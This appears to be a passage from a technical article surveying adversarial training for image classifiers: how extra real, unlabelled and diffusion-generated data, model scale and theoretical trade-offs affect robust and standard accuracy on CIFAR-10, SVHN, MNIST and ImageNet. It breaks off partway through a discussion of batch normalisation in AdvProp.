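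The grey background itself may explain much of the vulnerability. Schmidt and colleagues cite evidence that adversarially trained networks on MNIST learn to ignore brightness below a threshold, which removes most of an attacker's changes to a black background. If the background is already grey, a smaller change crosses the threshold. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation closely. The attack's success rate rises with how bright the attacker can make a background pixel, from about 10% at 0.30 of the brightness range to 52% at 0.34, 94% at 0.40 and nearly 100% at 0.51. The trend is the same whether the extra brightness comes from lower contrast, a lighter background or a looser limit on the attack.

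If this explanation is right, the training set lacks digits on grey backgrounds, and adding more digits on black backgrounds would not fill that gap. Distance from the training set is a poor way to detect it. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the contrast hardly changed the distances but removed most of the protection.

### Adding real photographs

Collecting more labelled photographs is expensive, but the extra examples may not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved this for the Gaussian model in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). An ordinary classifier trained on a few labelled examples is accurate enough to label the rest, although it isn't robust itself. Training a second classifier on all the examples can then make it robust.

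Carmon and colleagues applied the same method to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 labelled training photographs. They took another 500,000 from the much larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, using a classifier to choose images that seemed to belong to CIFAR-10's ten classes. They used an ordinary network to label these images, then adversarially trained a new network on all 550,000. The new network got 62.5% of test photographs right under attack, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier method of the same kind, which didn't use the extra images. Accuracy on unaltered photographs rose from 84.9% to 89.7%.

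Ordinary training on the same 550,000 photographs produced a network that was right 96.4% of the time without an attack and 0% of the time with one. The extra photographs made adversarial training work better but did not by themselves make a network robust. This counts against the simplest version of the missing-data account, in which enough ordinary photographs would remove the failures under any training method.

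SVHN provides a cleaner test of sample size because it comes with 531,000 extra labelled photographs, though these are easier to classify than the 73,000 in the main set. Adversarial training on the main set gave 75.3% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4/255. Adding the extra photographs raised this to 86.4% with their true labels and 86.0% with the labels hidden. Training on eight times as many photographs removed nearly half of the errors under attack, and almost all of that benefit came from the photographs rather than their labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently studied the same question on both collections.

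The returns diminish, however. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues got about half the gain from the first 100,000 extra photographs, although they found it hard to tune training equally well for each amount. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), going from 200,000 extra photographs to 500,000 added 1.83 percentage points. As more images are selected from the source collection, they become less likely to belong to any of CIFAR-10's classes.

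### Why generated images help

Another way to get more images is to generate them. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, trained image generators on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs. Their best generator was a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step. They labelled the generated pictures with an ordinary classifier and used them alongside the originals in adversarial training. With 100 million generated pictures, robust accuracy rose from 57.14% to 66.10%, higher than any entry on the main public leaderboard at the time, including those that used extra real photographs.

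This is surprising because the generator's images depend only on its design, random numbers and the same 50,000 photographs the classifier already had. In the Gaussian model, this method could not beat the lower bound, which applies to every learning algorithm, including one that trains a generator. The improvement on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from better use of the original photographs or from assumptions about images built into the generator. Earlier training methods seemed to need more data partly because they did not make full use of the data they had.

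Adversarial training makes poor use of a small training set because a large network can fit the area around each photograph separately. After a point, further training lowers robust accuracy on new photographs, a problem known as robust overfitting. Continually adding new photographs to the training set makes this kind of memorising harder.

The new pictures also need to differ from the originals. Gowal and colleagues compared pictures using an image classifier's internal representation. When they blended pairs of training photographs, a common way to enlarge a dataset, 90% of the results were closest to a training photograph and only 4% to a test photograph. Of the diffusion model's pictures, 29% were closest to a training photograph, 29% to a test photograph and 42% to another generated picture. The generator had filled in some of the space between training photographs, including areas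 near unseen test photographs.

The pictures don't have to be realistic to help a little. Gowal and colleagues also fitted a simple bell-shaped distribution to the pixel values of each class and drew random pictures from it. These were extremely blurry, but mixing them into training still raised robust accuracy by 0.93 percentage points. For a classifier of unlimited size, Gowal and colleagues proved that three conditions are sufficient:

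- The classifier that supplies the labels must be right on all realistic images.
- The generator must not produce images that are adversarial for that classifier.
- Every kind of realistic image must have some chance of appearing.

Random sampling rarely produces an adversarial image, so a non-robust classifier can supply the labels. These labels can be quite poor, since the method still reached 59.83% robust accuracy with labels from a classifier that was only 74.47% accurate.

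The third condition limits what generated data can do. If the dog company trained a generator on its own photographs, the generator would have no examples of dogs without the compression artefact and would probably produce dogs with it. Generated pictures can fill gaps between the examples in a sample, but they are much less likely to supply a kind of input the collection process never produced. Developers of language models have also tried training on generated prompts, which raises similar questions about coverage.

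Better generators helped more. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, switched to a newer diffusion model whose pictures looked no different to people but matched the training photographs better on a standard statistical measure. Their largest network reached 65.54% robust accuracy with 1 million generated pictures, 67.92% with 5 million and 70.69% with 50 million, and robust overfitting disappeared. They also trained longer with the larger sets, so the number of pictures doesn't account for all of the gain in accuracy.

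### Scaling up, and a possible ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far this approach could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the test loss, which combined performance with and without an attack:

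$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the fit determines the other values. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The last term, $E$, stays the same no matter how large the network and training set become. Better pictures lower $B$ and $E$.

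According to the formula, earlier researchers had used networks too large for their training sets. After correcting this and using more computing power, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% robust accuracy, with 93.68% on unaltered photographs. This took 300 million different generated pictures and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Searching for an attack on each picture made a training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

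The table shows progress on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The tests in the first three rows used weaker attacks than those in the later rows, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

| Source of the result | Extra training images | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | none | about 87% | 47% |
| Earlier method cited by Carmon and colleagues | none | 84.9% | 55.4% |
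| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 real | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last result was still the best on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for this task, in early April 2026. A later method called MeanSparse modified the same network and scored 75.28% on the leaderboard's standard set of attacks, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%.

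According to the fitted formula, robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect generated pictures and unlimited computing power. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful chips available in 2024. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments, so the predicted ceiling is much less certain than the finding that progress is slow.

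Bartoldson and colleagues then tested whether people could do better. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered photographs that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would get all the others right, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. With help from GPT-4's answers, the team judged 727 of these photographs invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid ones, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, for example because the attack had made a horse look like another animal. Leaving out the invalid photographs raised the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

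Three people from the research team are a very small sample, and the attacks targeted the network, not them. About a third of their errors were on photographs they also misclassified without any alteration. The match between the human score and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence. But where an attack has turned a horse into a convincing picture of something else, no amount of data should fix the error.

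### Model size

More data may not help if a network is too small to use it. In experiments by Gowal and colleagues, larger networks benefited more when the training set covered more kinds of images. Bartoldson and colleagues found that with high-quality images, the network and the training set should grow at about the same rate.

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a "law of robustness" for models that fit noisy training answers more closely than the noise warrants. For certain data distributions, such a model needs far more than $nd$ parameters for its output to change only gradually as the input changes, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the number of values in each. For CIFAR-10's original training set, $nd$ is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The largest network in the scaling experiments has about twice that many parameters, so even it isn't far above the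 threshold. This figure may be too high for photographs, however, because they vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

The law describes how a model behaves around its training examples, which doesn't guarantee robustness on new ones. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two. Let $\nu$ be the variance of the noise in the answers, $r$ the model's average squared error on the training set and $K$ the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. For attacks of size $\epsilon$, the average worst-case squared error on new data exceeds that on the training set by at least

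$$\nu - \big(\sqrt{r}+K\epsilon\big)^2.$$

If $\nu$ is 0.25, $r$ is 0.01 and $K\epsilon$ is 0.2, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.09, or 0.16. A smooth model that fits its training answers closely must also have a low error on the training set under attack, but no model can predict the noise in new answers. A model can therefore be much more robust on its training set than on new data, as happened with the CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues. That network's gap probably had other causes too, since CIFAR-10 photographs have fairly reliable labels.

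More and colleagues also consider a version of the law for any data distribution, in which $K$ must grow at least in proportion to $n^{1/d}$. This hardly constrains image classifiers, because with $d$ at 3,072, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.004 for 50,000 examples and 1.006 for 300 million. When they considered only models with low error, the bound depended on the size of the attack and the number of examples. These are all lower bounds, so a developer can't use them to work out how many photographs or parameters would be enough.

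### Missing data or inefficient learning

The experiments support the view that small samples cause some adversarial failures. Robust accuracy rose in every experiment that added suitable images, and the real photographs on SVHN produced a large gain with the same classes. Robust accuracy is also lower on harder tasks with fewer examples per class. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training photographs as CIFAR-10 but divides them among ten times as many classes. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench, which Wang and colleagues trained in 2023, had a robust accuracy of 42.66%. The finer distinctions between classes probably also contribute to the lower score.

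Extra photographs made networks more robust only when the training itself aimed at robustness, by using adversarial inputs or, in other experiments by Carmon and colleagues, random noise. Much of the later progress came from pictures that added no new observations of the world. Both facts suggest that the training method limits robustness at least as much as the sample does. People recognise altered photographs without having seen 300 million generated variations of them, so a learner with better built-in assumptions might need far fewer examples. Even the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues tested were confident about a much wider range of images than a class of natural photographs covers, so progress may depend more on teaching networks when not to recognise an object than on collecting more pictures of it.

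## Why worst-case training can lower or raise typical accuracy

Adversarial training often makes a network less accurate on unaltered photographs. Carmon and colleagues found that it lowered standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 7 percentage points. Theorists have traced such losses to the task, the size of the training set and the training method. Under some conditions in their models, adversarial training leaves typical accuracy unchanged or raises it.

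### A cost that more data cannot remove

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which the loss is unavoidable. The correct answer $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature is strong but imperfect, and $d$ other features each carry a trace of the answer under a lot of noise:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

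Suppose $p$ is 0.95, $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03. The strong feature gives the right answer 95% of the time. A single weak feature is right only about 51% of the time, but the sign of the average of all 10,000 is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 barely affects the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1. The same change shifts the mean of each weak feature from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, so all 10,000 now tend to point to the wrong answer.

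Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the attacker can change each feature by at least $2\eta$, a classifier with a standard error rate of $e$ has

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,e.$$

When $p$ is 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The bound follows from counting the inputs on which the strong and weak features disagree. Among 1,000 ordinary inputs, the strong feature is wrong on 50. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes 10 mistakes, so it must follow the weak features on at least 40 of those 50, or 80%. Under attack, the strong feature is still right on 950 inputs, but the weak features indicate the wrong class. These inputs look exactly like the 50 ordinary ones on which the features disagreed, so the classifier follows the weak features on at least 80% of them too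 and gets at most 190 right.

This argument depends only on the task's probabilities, so it holds even with unlimited training data. The most robust classifier uses only the strong feature and is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for a common kind of linear classifier, adversarial training finds this solution, while ordinary training leads to more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. They saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. A classifier restricted to the most predictive pixels was fairly robust without adversarial training, and giving it more pixels raised its standard accuracy but lowered its robustness.

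Adversarial training lowers accuracy by almost 5 percentage points when typical inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. If the weak features were artifacts of data collection and didn't predict the answer on the inputs the classifier met in use, a classifier that relied on their average would be right half the time. The adversarially trained classifier would still be right 95% of the time.

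### Whether real classes overlap

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images are not like this. They call a distribution $r$-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. They proved that every such distribution has a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than $r$. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest possible example. A change smaller than $r$ leaves the input less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the label stays the same.

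They then measured the distances in four image collections. The distance between two images here is the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual limit on perturbations is measured the same way.

| Collection | Closest test and training images of different classes | Closest training images of different classes | Usual limit on changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
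| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Every distance is more than twice the limit. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, this holds only after removing a handful of images that were very noisy or appeared twice with different labels. The classes in the task that Tsipras and colleagues invented are not separated, because its bell-shaped noise sometimes puts inputs from opposite classes arbitrarily close together. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic.

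The measurements are weaker evidence than they look, because they describe only samples. Consider a sample of 50,000 examples from a version of the Tsipras task with 3,072 weak features, as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph has pixel values. With $\eta$ at $3/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.054, the attacker needs changes of 0.108. The closest two examples from opposite classes would typically still differ by about 3.8 in some feature, or 35 times the size of the attack, because points in thousands of dimensions are almost always far apart in at least one of them. In CIFAR-10, the corresponding ratio is about 7. The Tsipras sample would therefore pass the separation test easily, even though no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new examples from the task.

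Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they proved their theorem for whole distributions but took their measurements on actual data. The measurements establish that some classifier would be accurate and robust on these particular test sets. Extending this to new photographs requires assuming that the images in the collections represent everything the classes contain.

Even if such a classifier exists, it can be hard to learn. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) illustrates the difficulty with two classes of points in a plane. Any straight line between the classes has perfect standard accuracy. But if the gap is barely wide enough for any line to withstand the attack, only one line does, and a learner needs examples close to the edge of each class to locate it. A training set without such examples can still be adequate for standard accuracy.

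Yang and colleagues blame the remaining gap on training methods. Like Schmidt and colleagues, they found that adversarially trained networks resisted attacks much better on their training photographs than on new ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this difference. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, add evidence that part of the loss of accuracy is avoidable. They identified the training photographs that a network classified correctly but could misclassify after a tenth of the usual perturbation. Training with much weaker perturbations of these photographs hardly affected the network's robustness, and well-chosen ones raised its accuracy on unaltered images.

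### A correct example that makes the fit worse

Human vision provides another argument that the trade-off is not inevitable. People's answers do not change when they cannot notice a perturbation, so a classifier that is both robust and accurate already exists. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, and pointed out that people score lower than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, accept the human example and look for the cause of the lost accuracy in the limited number of training examples. They show that adding correctly labelled examples can increase a model's average error even when a perfect model exists and the labels contain no noise.

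A model with two weights is enough to see how. Suppose that the correct output is 4 times the first feature and doesn't depend on the second, so the true weights are (4, 0). The features are independent and average zero, with variances of 1 and 100. A model with weights $(w_1, w_2)$ then has an average squared error of

$$1\cdot(w_1-4)^2+100\cdot w_2^2.$$

Suppose also that the training data don't constrain either weight, for instance because both features were zero in every example. Many weights then fit the data equally well. Raghunathan and colleagues study a learner that always chooses the ones with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm fit. Here that fit is (0, 0), with an error of 16.

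Now a developer adds the input (1, 1) with its correct output, 4. The weights must add up to 4, and the smallest pair that does so is (2, 2). This moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further away. Because the second feature varies so much, the harm from the second change outweighs the gain from the first, and the error rises to 404.

| Data | Variances | Fitted weights | Average squared error |
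|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about either weight | 1 and 100 | (0, 0) | 16 |
| Added point (1, 1) with output 4 | 1 and 100 | (2, 2) | 404 |
| Added point (1, 1) with output 4 | 1 and 1 | (2, 2) | 8 |
| Added point and unlabelled inputs | 1 and 100 | (3.96, 0.04) | 0.16 |

If both variances are 1, the same point cuts the error from 16 to 8. The condition that Raghunathan and colleagues derive for a two-weight example like this one implies that, with true weights of (4, 0), the added point increases the error exactly when the second variance is more than three times the first. The new information is correct in every case, so the harm comes from how the learner chooses weights that the data don't determine. It penalizes both weights equally, but a mistake in the second weight adds 100 times as much to the error as an equal mistake in the first.

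Raghunathan and colleagues also prove that extra examples cannot hurt if the features are uncorrelated and all have the same variance, or if the training set determines every weight. In the example, adding (1, −1) with output 4 as well as (1, 1) would leave (4, 0) as the only solution and reduce the error to zero. A single added point is also safe if it lies along a direction in which the features vary independently of the rest. For example, the point (1, 0) with output 4 would fix the first weight and leave the second unchanged.

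Adversarial training uses small alterations of existing examples, and the point (1, 1) is not one. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the effect of such alterations by fitting a curve. The true function is a staircase, and a handful of training points lie roughly along a straight line. An ordinary method for fitting smooth curves produces that line, which has a small error everywhere. If the curve must also fit slightly shifted copies of each point, it has to be flat around each one. To meet these constraints, the curve bends in ways that cause large errors where training points are scarce.

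Their remedy uses unlabelled inputs, which reveal how much each feature varies. The learner still has to fit the added point, but among the weights that do so it chooses those that change the original model's predictions least on the unlabelled inputs. In the example, the original model always predicts 0, so the learner minimises $w_1^2+100w_2^2$ while keeping $w_1+w_2=4$. This gives

$$w_1=\frac{4}{1.01}\approx 3.96,\qquad w_2=\frac{0.04}{1.01}\approx 0.04,$$

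and an error of about 0.16, far below the original 16.

The method is called robust self-training, and Carmon and colleagues used a version of it when they added unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear regression with noiseless labels, it never increases the standard error and reaches the best possible robust error. The unlabelled inputs must come from the distribution on which typical performance matters. If the second feature varied little in the unlabelled inputs but a lot in use, the learner would again give it too much weight.

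### When more data helps and when it hurts

If adversarial training lowers standard accuracy because the training set is finite, the drop should shrink as the set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10, where the gap in standard error between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier reported what looks like the opposite. With few training examples, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, most clearly on the handwritten digits of MNIST. With more examples the benefit faded, and standard accuracy eventually fell below that of ordinary training.

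Both patterns can occur in one task. Take the Tsipras task with 100 weak features and $\eta$ at 0.3, and let the attacker change each feature by 0.6. For simplicity, the strong feature always has a weight of 1, and the learner chooses a weight between −1 and 1 for each weak feature. It uses a loss that falls steadily as the weighted total moves towards the right answer. Ordinary training then gives every weak feature a weight of 1 or −1, according to whether the feature agreed or disagreed with the answers on average in the training set. In adversarial training, each weight also gives the attacker something to exploit. The learner therefore keeps a feature only if its average agreement or disagreement is larger than 0.6, and sets the other weights to zero. The true average agreement is 0.3, so a weak feature survives only by luck. The approximate standard accuracies are:

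| Training examples | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 81% |
| 10 | 98% | 92% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 86% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 94% |

With one example, many weights have the wrong sign, and adversarial training removes more noise than information by discarding the least certain ones. With 10 examples, it keeps about 17 of the 100 weak features, nearly all with the right sign, but ordinary training can now use all of them. With 30 examples, adversarial training keeps only about five, which are too few to predict well but noisy enough to obscure the strong feature, so the extra data makes the classifier worse. With 100 examples, it keeps hardly any, and accuracy approaches the 95% that the strong feature gives by itself.

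With few training examples, adversarial training is more accurate than standard training. As the sample grows, it falls behind, and the gap widens and then narrows. An experiment could find the gap growing or shrinking depending on the sample sizes it covers, so the two sets of measurements don't contradict each other. The dispute is over how large a gap remains with plenty of data. In this task it settles near 5 points, because the weak features are both predictive and fragile. In the regression example it goes to zero once the data determine both weights.

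### When robust accuracy falls too

Adversarial training can even lower robust accuracy, the quantity it is meant to raise. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* proves this for a linear task in which one feature determines the answer perfectly and the others are noise. The attacker may change only the informative feature, and by too little to alter the correct answer. There are fewer training examples than features, and the learner chooses the classifier that separates the training examples by the widest margin. Under these conditions, training against a larger attack always raises robust error.

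The paper's experiments include a case with 50 training examples and 1,000 features, where the informative feature is 6 for one class and −6 for the other. If the noise in each remaining feature has a standard deviation of 1, noise alone would let the learner separate the two classes by a margin of about 4.4, because there are so few examples in so many dimensions. The learner combines the two sources in proportion to the margin each offers, so ordinary training weights the informative feature and the noise in a ratio of about 6 to 4.4. If the attacker can reduce the 6 to 2, the ratio in adversarial training falls to about 2 to 4.4, which shifts weight from the only informative feature to accidental patterns in the sample.

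When the attacker makes that same change to new examples, the ordinary classifier is wrong about 0.3% of the time and the adversarially trained one about 18%. The adversarially trained classifier reacts less to changes in the informative feature, but it makes so many more mistakes on unaltered examples that it also does worse under attack.

This result concerns attacks that reduce the information about the class, such as covering part of an object. The usual faint pixel changes can instead target many fragile features, and adversarial training helps in the Tsipras task by reducing the weight on those features. In experiments with real images, the researchers covered 2-by-2-pixel patches in CIFAR-10 photographs. In photographs of water birds and land birds, they blurred the bird as if it were moving or changed the lighting on it. Adversarial training against these changes gave a higher robust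 error than ordinary training when training sets were small, but a lower one on CIFAR-10 when the training set was large.

### A constant loss with unlimited data

In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026), Kumano proved when worst-case training still lowers typical accuracy after sample size has stopped mattering. The theorem concerns a simplified transformer that receives labelled examples in its input and classifies one more example without changing its parameters. Each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points, and the two clouds have opposite centres and the same spread. Kumano let both the number of training tasks and the number of labelled examples per task go to infinity.

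If the features vary independently, with mean $\mu_i y$ and variance $\lambda_i$, the most accurate classifier gives the $i$-th feature a weight of $\mu_i/\lambda_i$. The most robust one, which adversarial training finds, uses

$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an attack and grows with the size of the permitted change. If all the informative features have the same variance, adding $\tau$ scales every weight equally, which leaves the classifier's answers unchanged and costs nothing. If the variances differ, the weights change relative to each other. Kumano proved that the standard error then exceeds the lowest possible one by a fixed positive amount, however much data the model receives.

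The size of this loss depends heavily on the attack. In an invented example, one feature has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so it is precise but easy to reverse. A second feature, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, is noisy but hard to reverse. The attack can change both features, up to a limit on the overall length of the change.

| Largest change | Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
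|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | ordinary | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| 0.05 | adversarial | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| 0.45 | ordinary | 98.7% | 3.7% |
| 0.45 | adversarial | 85.3% | 78.8% |

An attack of size 0.05 is too small to reverse the precise feature, and training against that attack lowers standard accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. With an attack of size 0.45, relying on the precise feature lowers accuracy under attack, so the adversarially trained model barely uses it and its standard accuracy falls by 13 points.

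The mechanism resembles the one Tsipras and colleagues described, but it doesn't need thousands of weak features. The theorem is consistent with the separation argument because bell-shaped clouds always overlap. Its formula also suggests why adversarial training can help when data are scarce. Adding $\tau$ to every variance is equivalent to penalising large weights, a standard way to stop a model from fitting the noise in a small sample.

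### The shortest boundary

When the permitted change is very small, adversarial training mostly acts as a tie-breaker between equally accurate classifiers. Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, start from an exact identity for tasks with two classes. When the attacker can move each input by less than $\varepsilon$,

$$\text{error under attack}=\text{standard error}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon.$$

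The last term is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie so close to its boundary that the attacker can push them across. For small $\varepsilon$, these inputs form a thin strip along the boundary. Their share is roughly $\varepsilon$ times the length of the boundary, with more weight on stretches where inputs are common.

If both answers are equally likely for every input in some region, any boundary through that region gives the same standard accuracy. Suppose inputs there have a density of 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. A straight boundary of length 1 then adds 0.01 to the error under attack, and a winding boundary of length 3 adds 0.03, so minimising that error selects the straight one. Bungert and Stinson proved that as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, adversarial training approaches a classifier with the shortest boundary among the most accurate ones, where length is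 weighted by the density of inputs. The proof requires a sufficiently regular boundary and assumes that the learner knows the distribution and can use any classifier.

In October 2026, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues extended this result to neural networks with one hidden layer and a finite training set in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. As the network and the training set grow and the perturbations shrink at suitable rates, the best-fitting networks approach a classifier with the highest possible accuracy. Among the classifiers with that accuracy, it is one that minimises a combination of how steeply the output changes with the input, which corresponds to the length of the boundary, and how complex the network is. The theorem covers an objective that matches adversarial training only for certain losses, and it assumes that training finds a near-optimal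 solution.

Since all the candidates are equally accurate, this selection has no effect on typical accuracy in the limit. It can have an effect with a finite sample, because an ordinary network can learn a winding boundary just to fit its particular training points. Lunk and colleagues show this in a two-dimensional example where the ordinary boundary oscillates and the adversarially trained one is mostly straight segments. A preference for short boundaries could raise accuracy where the winding is a mistake and lower it where the true boundary winds.

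Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, consider the case where there is a single most accurate classifier. They prove that adversarial training moves its boundary by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the boundary is smooth, or a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it has corners. The two answers are almost equally likely near this boundary, so a small shift adds little error. Under their assumptions, standard error increases by at most order $\varepsilon^2$ for a smooth boundary and order $\varepsilon$ for one with corners.

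This doesn't contradict Kumano's theorem, in which the loss is constant for an attack of fixed size and shrinks as the attack shrinks. The reassuring result also requires a learner flexible enough to represent any boundary, and a great deal of data. For finite samples, the result from Morris and colleagues requires a number of examples that grows like $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$, where $d$ is the dimension and $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. With $C$ at 2, $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and only ten dimensions, $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ is $10^{20}$.

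### Conditions for a cost, no effect or a gain

Adversarial training lowers typical accuracy when one of these conditions holds:

- The most accurate answers depend on features that the permitted changes can reverse, and those features also predict the answer in typical inputs. More data does not remove this cost.
- The data leave part of the model undetermined, and the learner's way of filling the gap turns correct altered examples into large errors on common inputs. More labelled data or suitable unlabelled data can remove this cost.
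- The permitted changes hide information about the class and the training set is small, so that the learner turns to accidental patterns. Robust accuracy can then fall as well.

It has little or no effect on typical accuracy in these cases:

- The best robust classifier is also the most accurate one, as with bell-shaped classes whose informative features have equal variances, or with well-separated classes when the learner finds the right boundary.
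- The permitted changes are very small, data are plentiful and the learner is flexible, so that training only chooses between classifiers of nearly equal accuracy.

It raises typical accuracy in these cases:

- The training set is small, and the permitted changes are ones that a good classifier for the task would ignore anyway. Training against them then reduces the fitting of noise.
- The added examples correct the weights that matter most on typical inputs, as in the regression example with equal variances.
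- The permitted changes separate confounded features, and the unwanted feature fails in use, as the compression artefact does in the dog example.

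## Measured effects on typical accuracy in images and sound

Adversarial training improved typical accuracy in an early test. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST's handwritten digits, giving equal weight to each original picture and a copy altered by the fast gradient sign method. The attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which leaves the digits readable. The error rate on MNIST's 10,000 unaltered test digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%.

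A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, gained more. It overfitted slightly with ordinary training and had an error of 1.14%, while with adversarial training its error averaged 0.782% over five runs. Some of that difference may come from when training stopped, because Goodfellow and colleagues ended the adversarial runs based on the error on altered digits, which was still changing after the ordinary error had levelled off.

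They attributed the gain to regularisation, meaning that the altered digits stopped the network from fitting accidents of the training set. They also compared the method to requesting labels for new inputs, with a simple rule copying each label from the nearest known example. The altered digits hardly ever occur naturally, so the lower error on ordinary digits is not evidence that they supplied cases missing from the training set.

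### The usual loss on photographs

Adversarial training usually lowers typical accuracy on photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) cite earlier losses of about 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet. They also found that EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized convolutional network, correctly classified 81.7% of unaltered ImageNet photographs after ordinary training and 78.2% after training only on adversarially altered photographs, with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel.

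Vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate them to one another, have since replaced convolutional networks in much of this research. *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* (Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues, 2022) reports 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet for ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, with ordinary training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 75.5% for the same design after training only on altered pictures, and 54.5% under attack. The two training methods also differ in other ways, so the difference of about 4 points is only a rough measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

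### How AdvProp turns the loss into a gain

Xie and colleagues suspected that the drop in accuracy occurs because altered and unaltered photographs have different distributions, so a network that trains only on altered photographs does worse on unaltered ones. When they switched to unaltered photographs for the last part of training, EfficientNet-B3's accuracy recovered to 81.5%. The much larger EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.8%, slightly above the 84.5% it got from ordinary training.

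Training on clean and adversarial images together complicates batch normalisation, a step in many convolutional networks. During training, each normalisation layer takes the internal values for a batch of images, subtracts the batch's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that later layers receive values on a steady scale. Suppose an internal value averages 0 on clean photographs and 2 on adversarial ones, with a variance of 1 in each group. A half-and-half mixture has an average of 1 and a variance of 2, so after normalisation the clean photographs average −0.71 and the adversarial ones 0.71. If each group were normalised separately, both would average 0 with a variance of 1.

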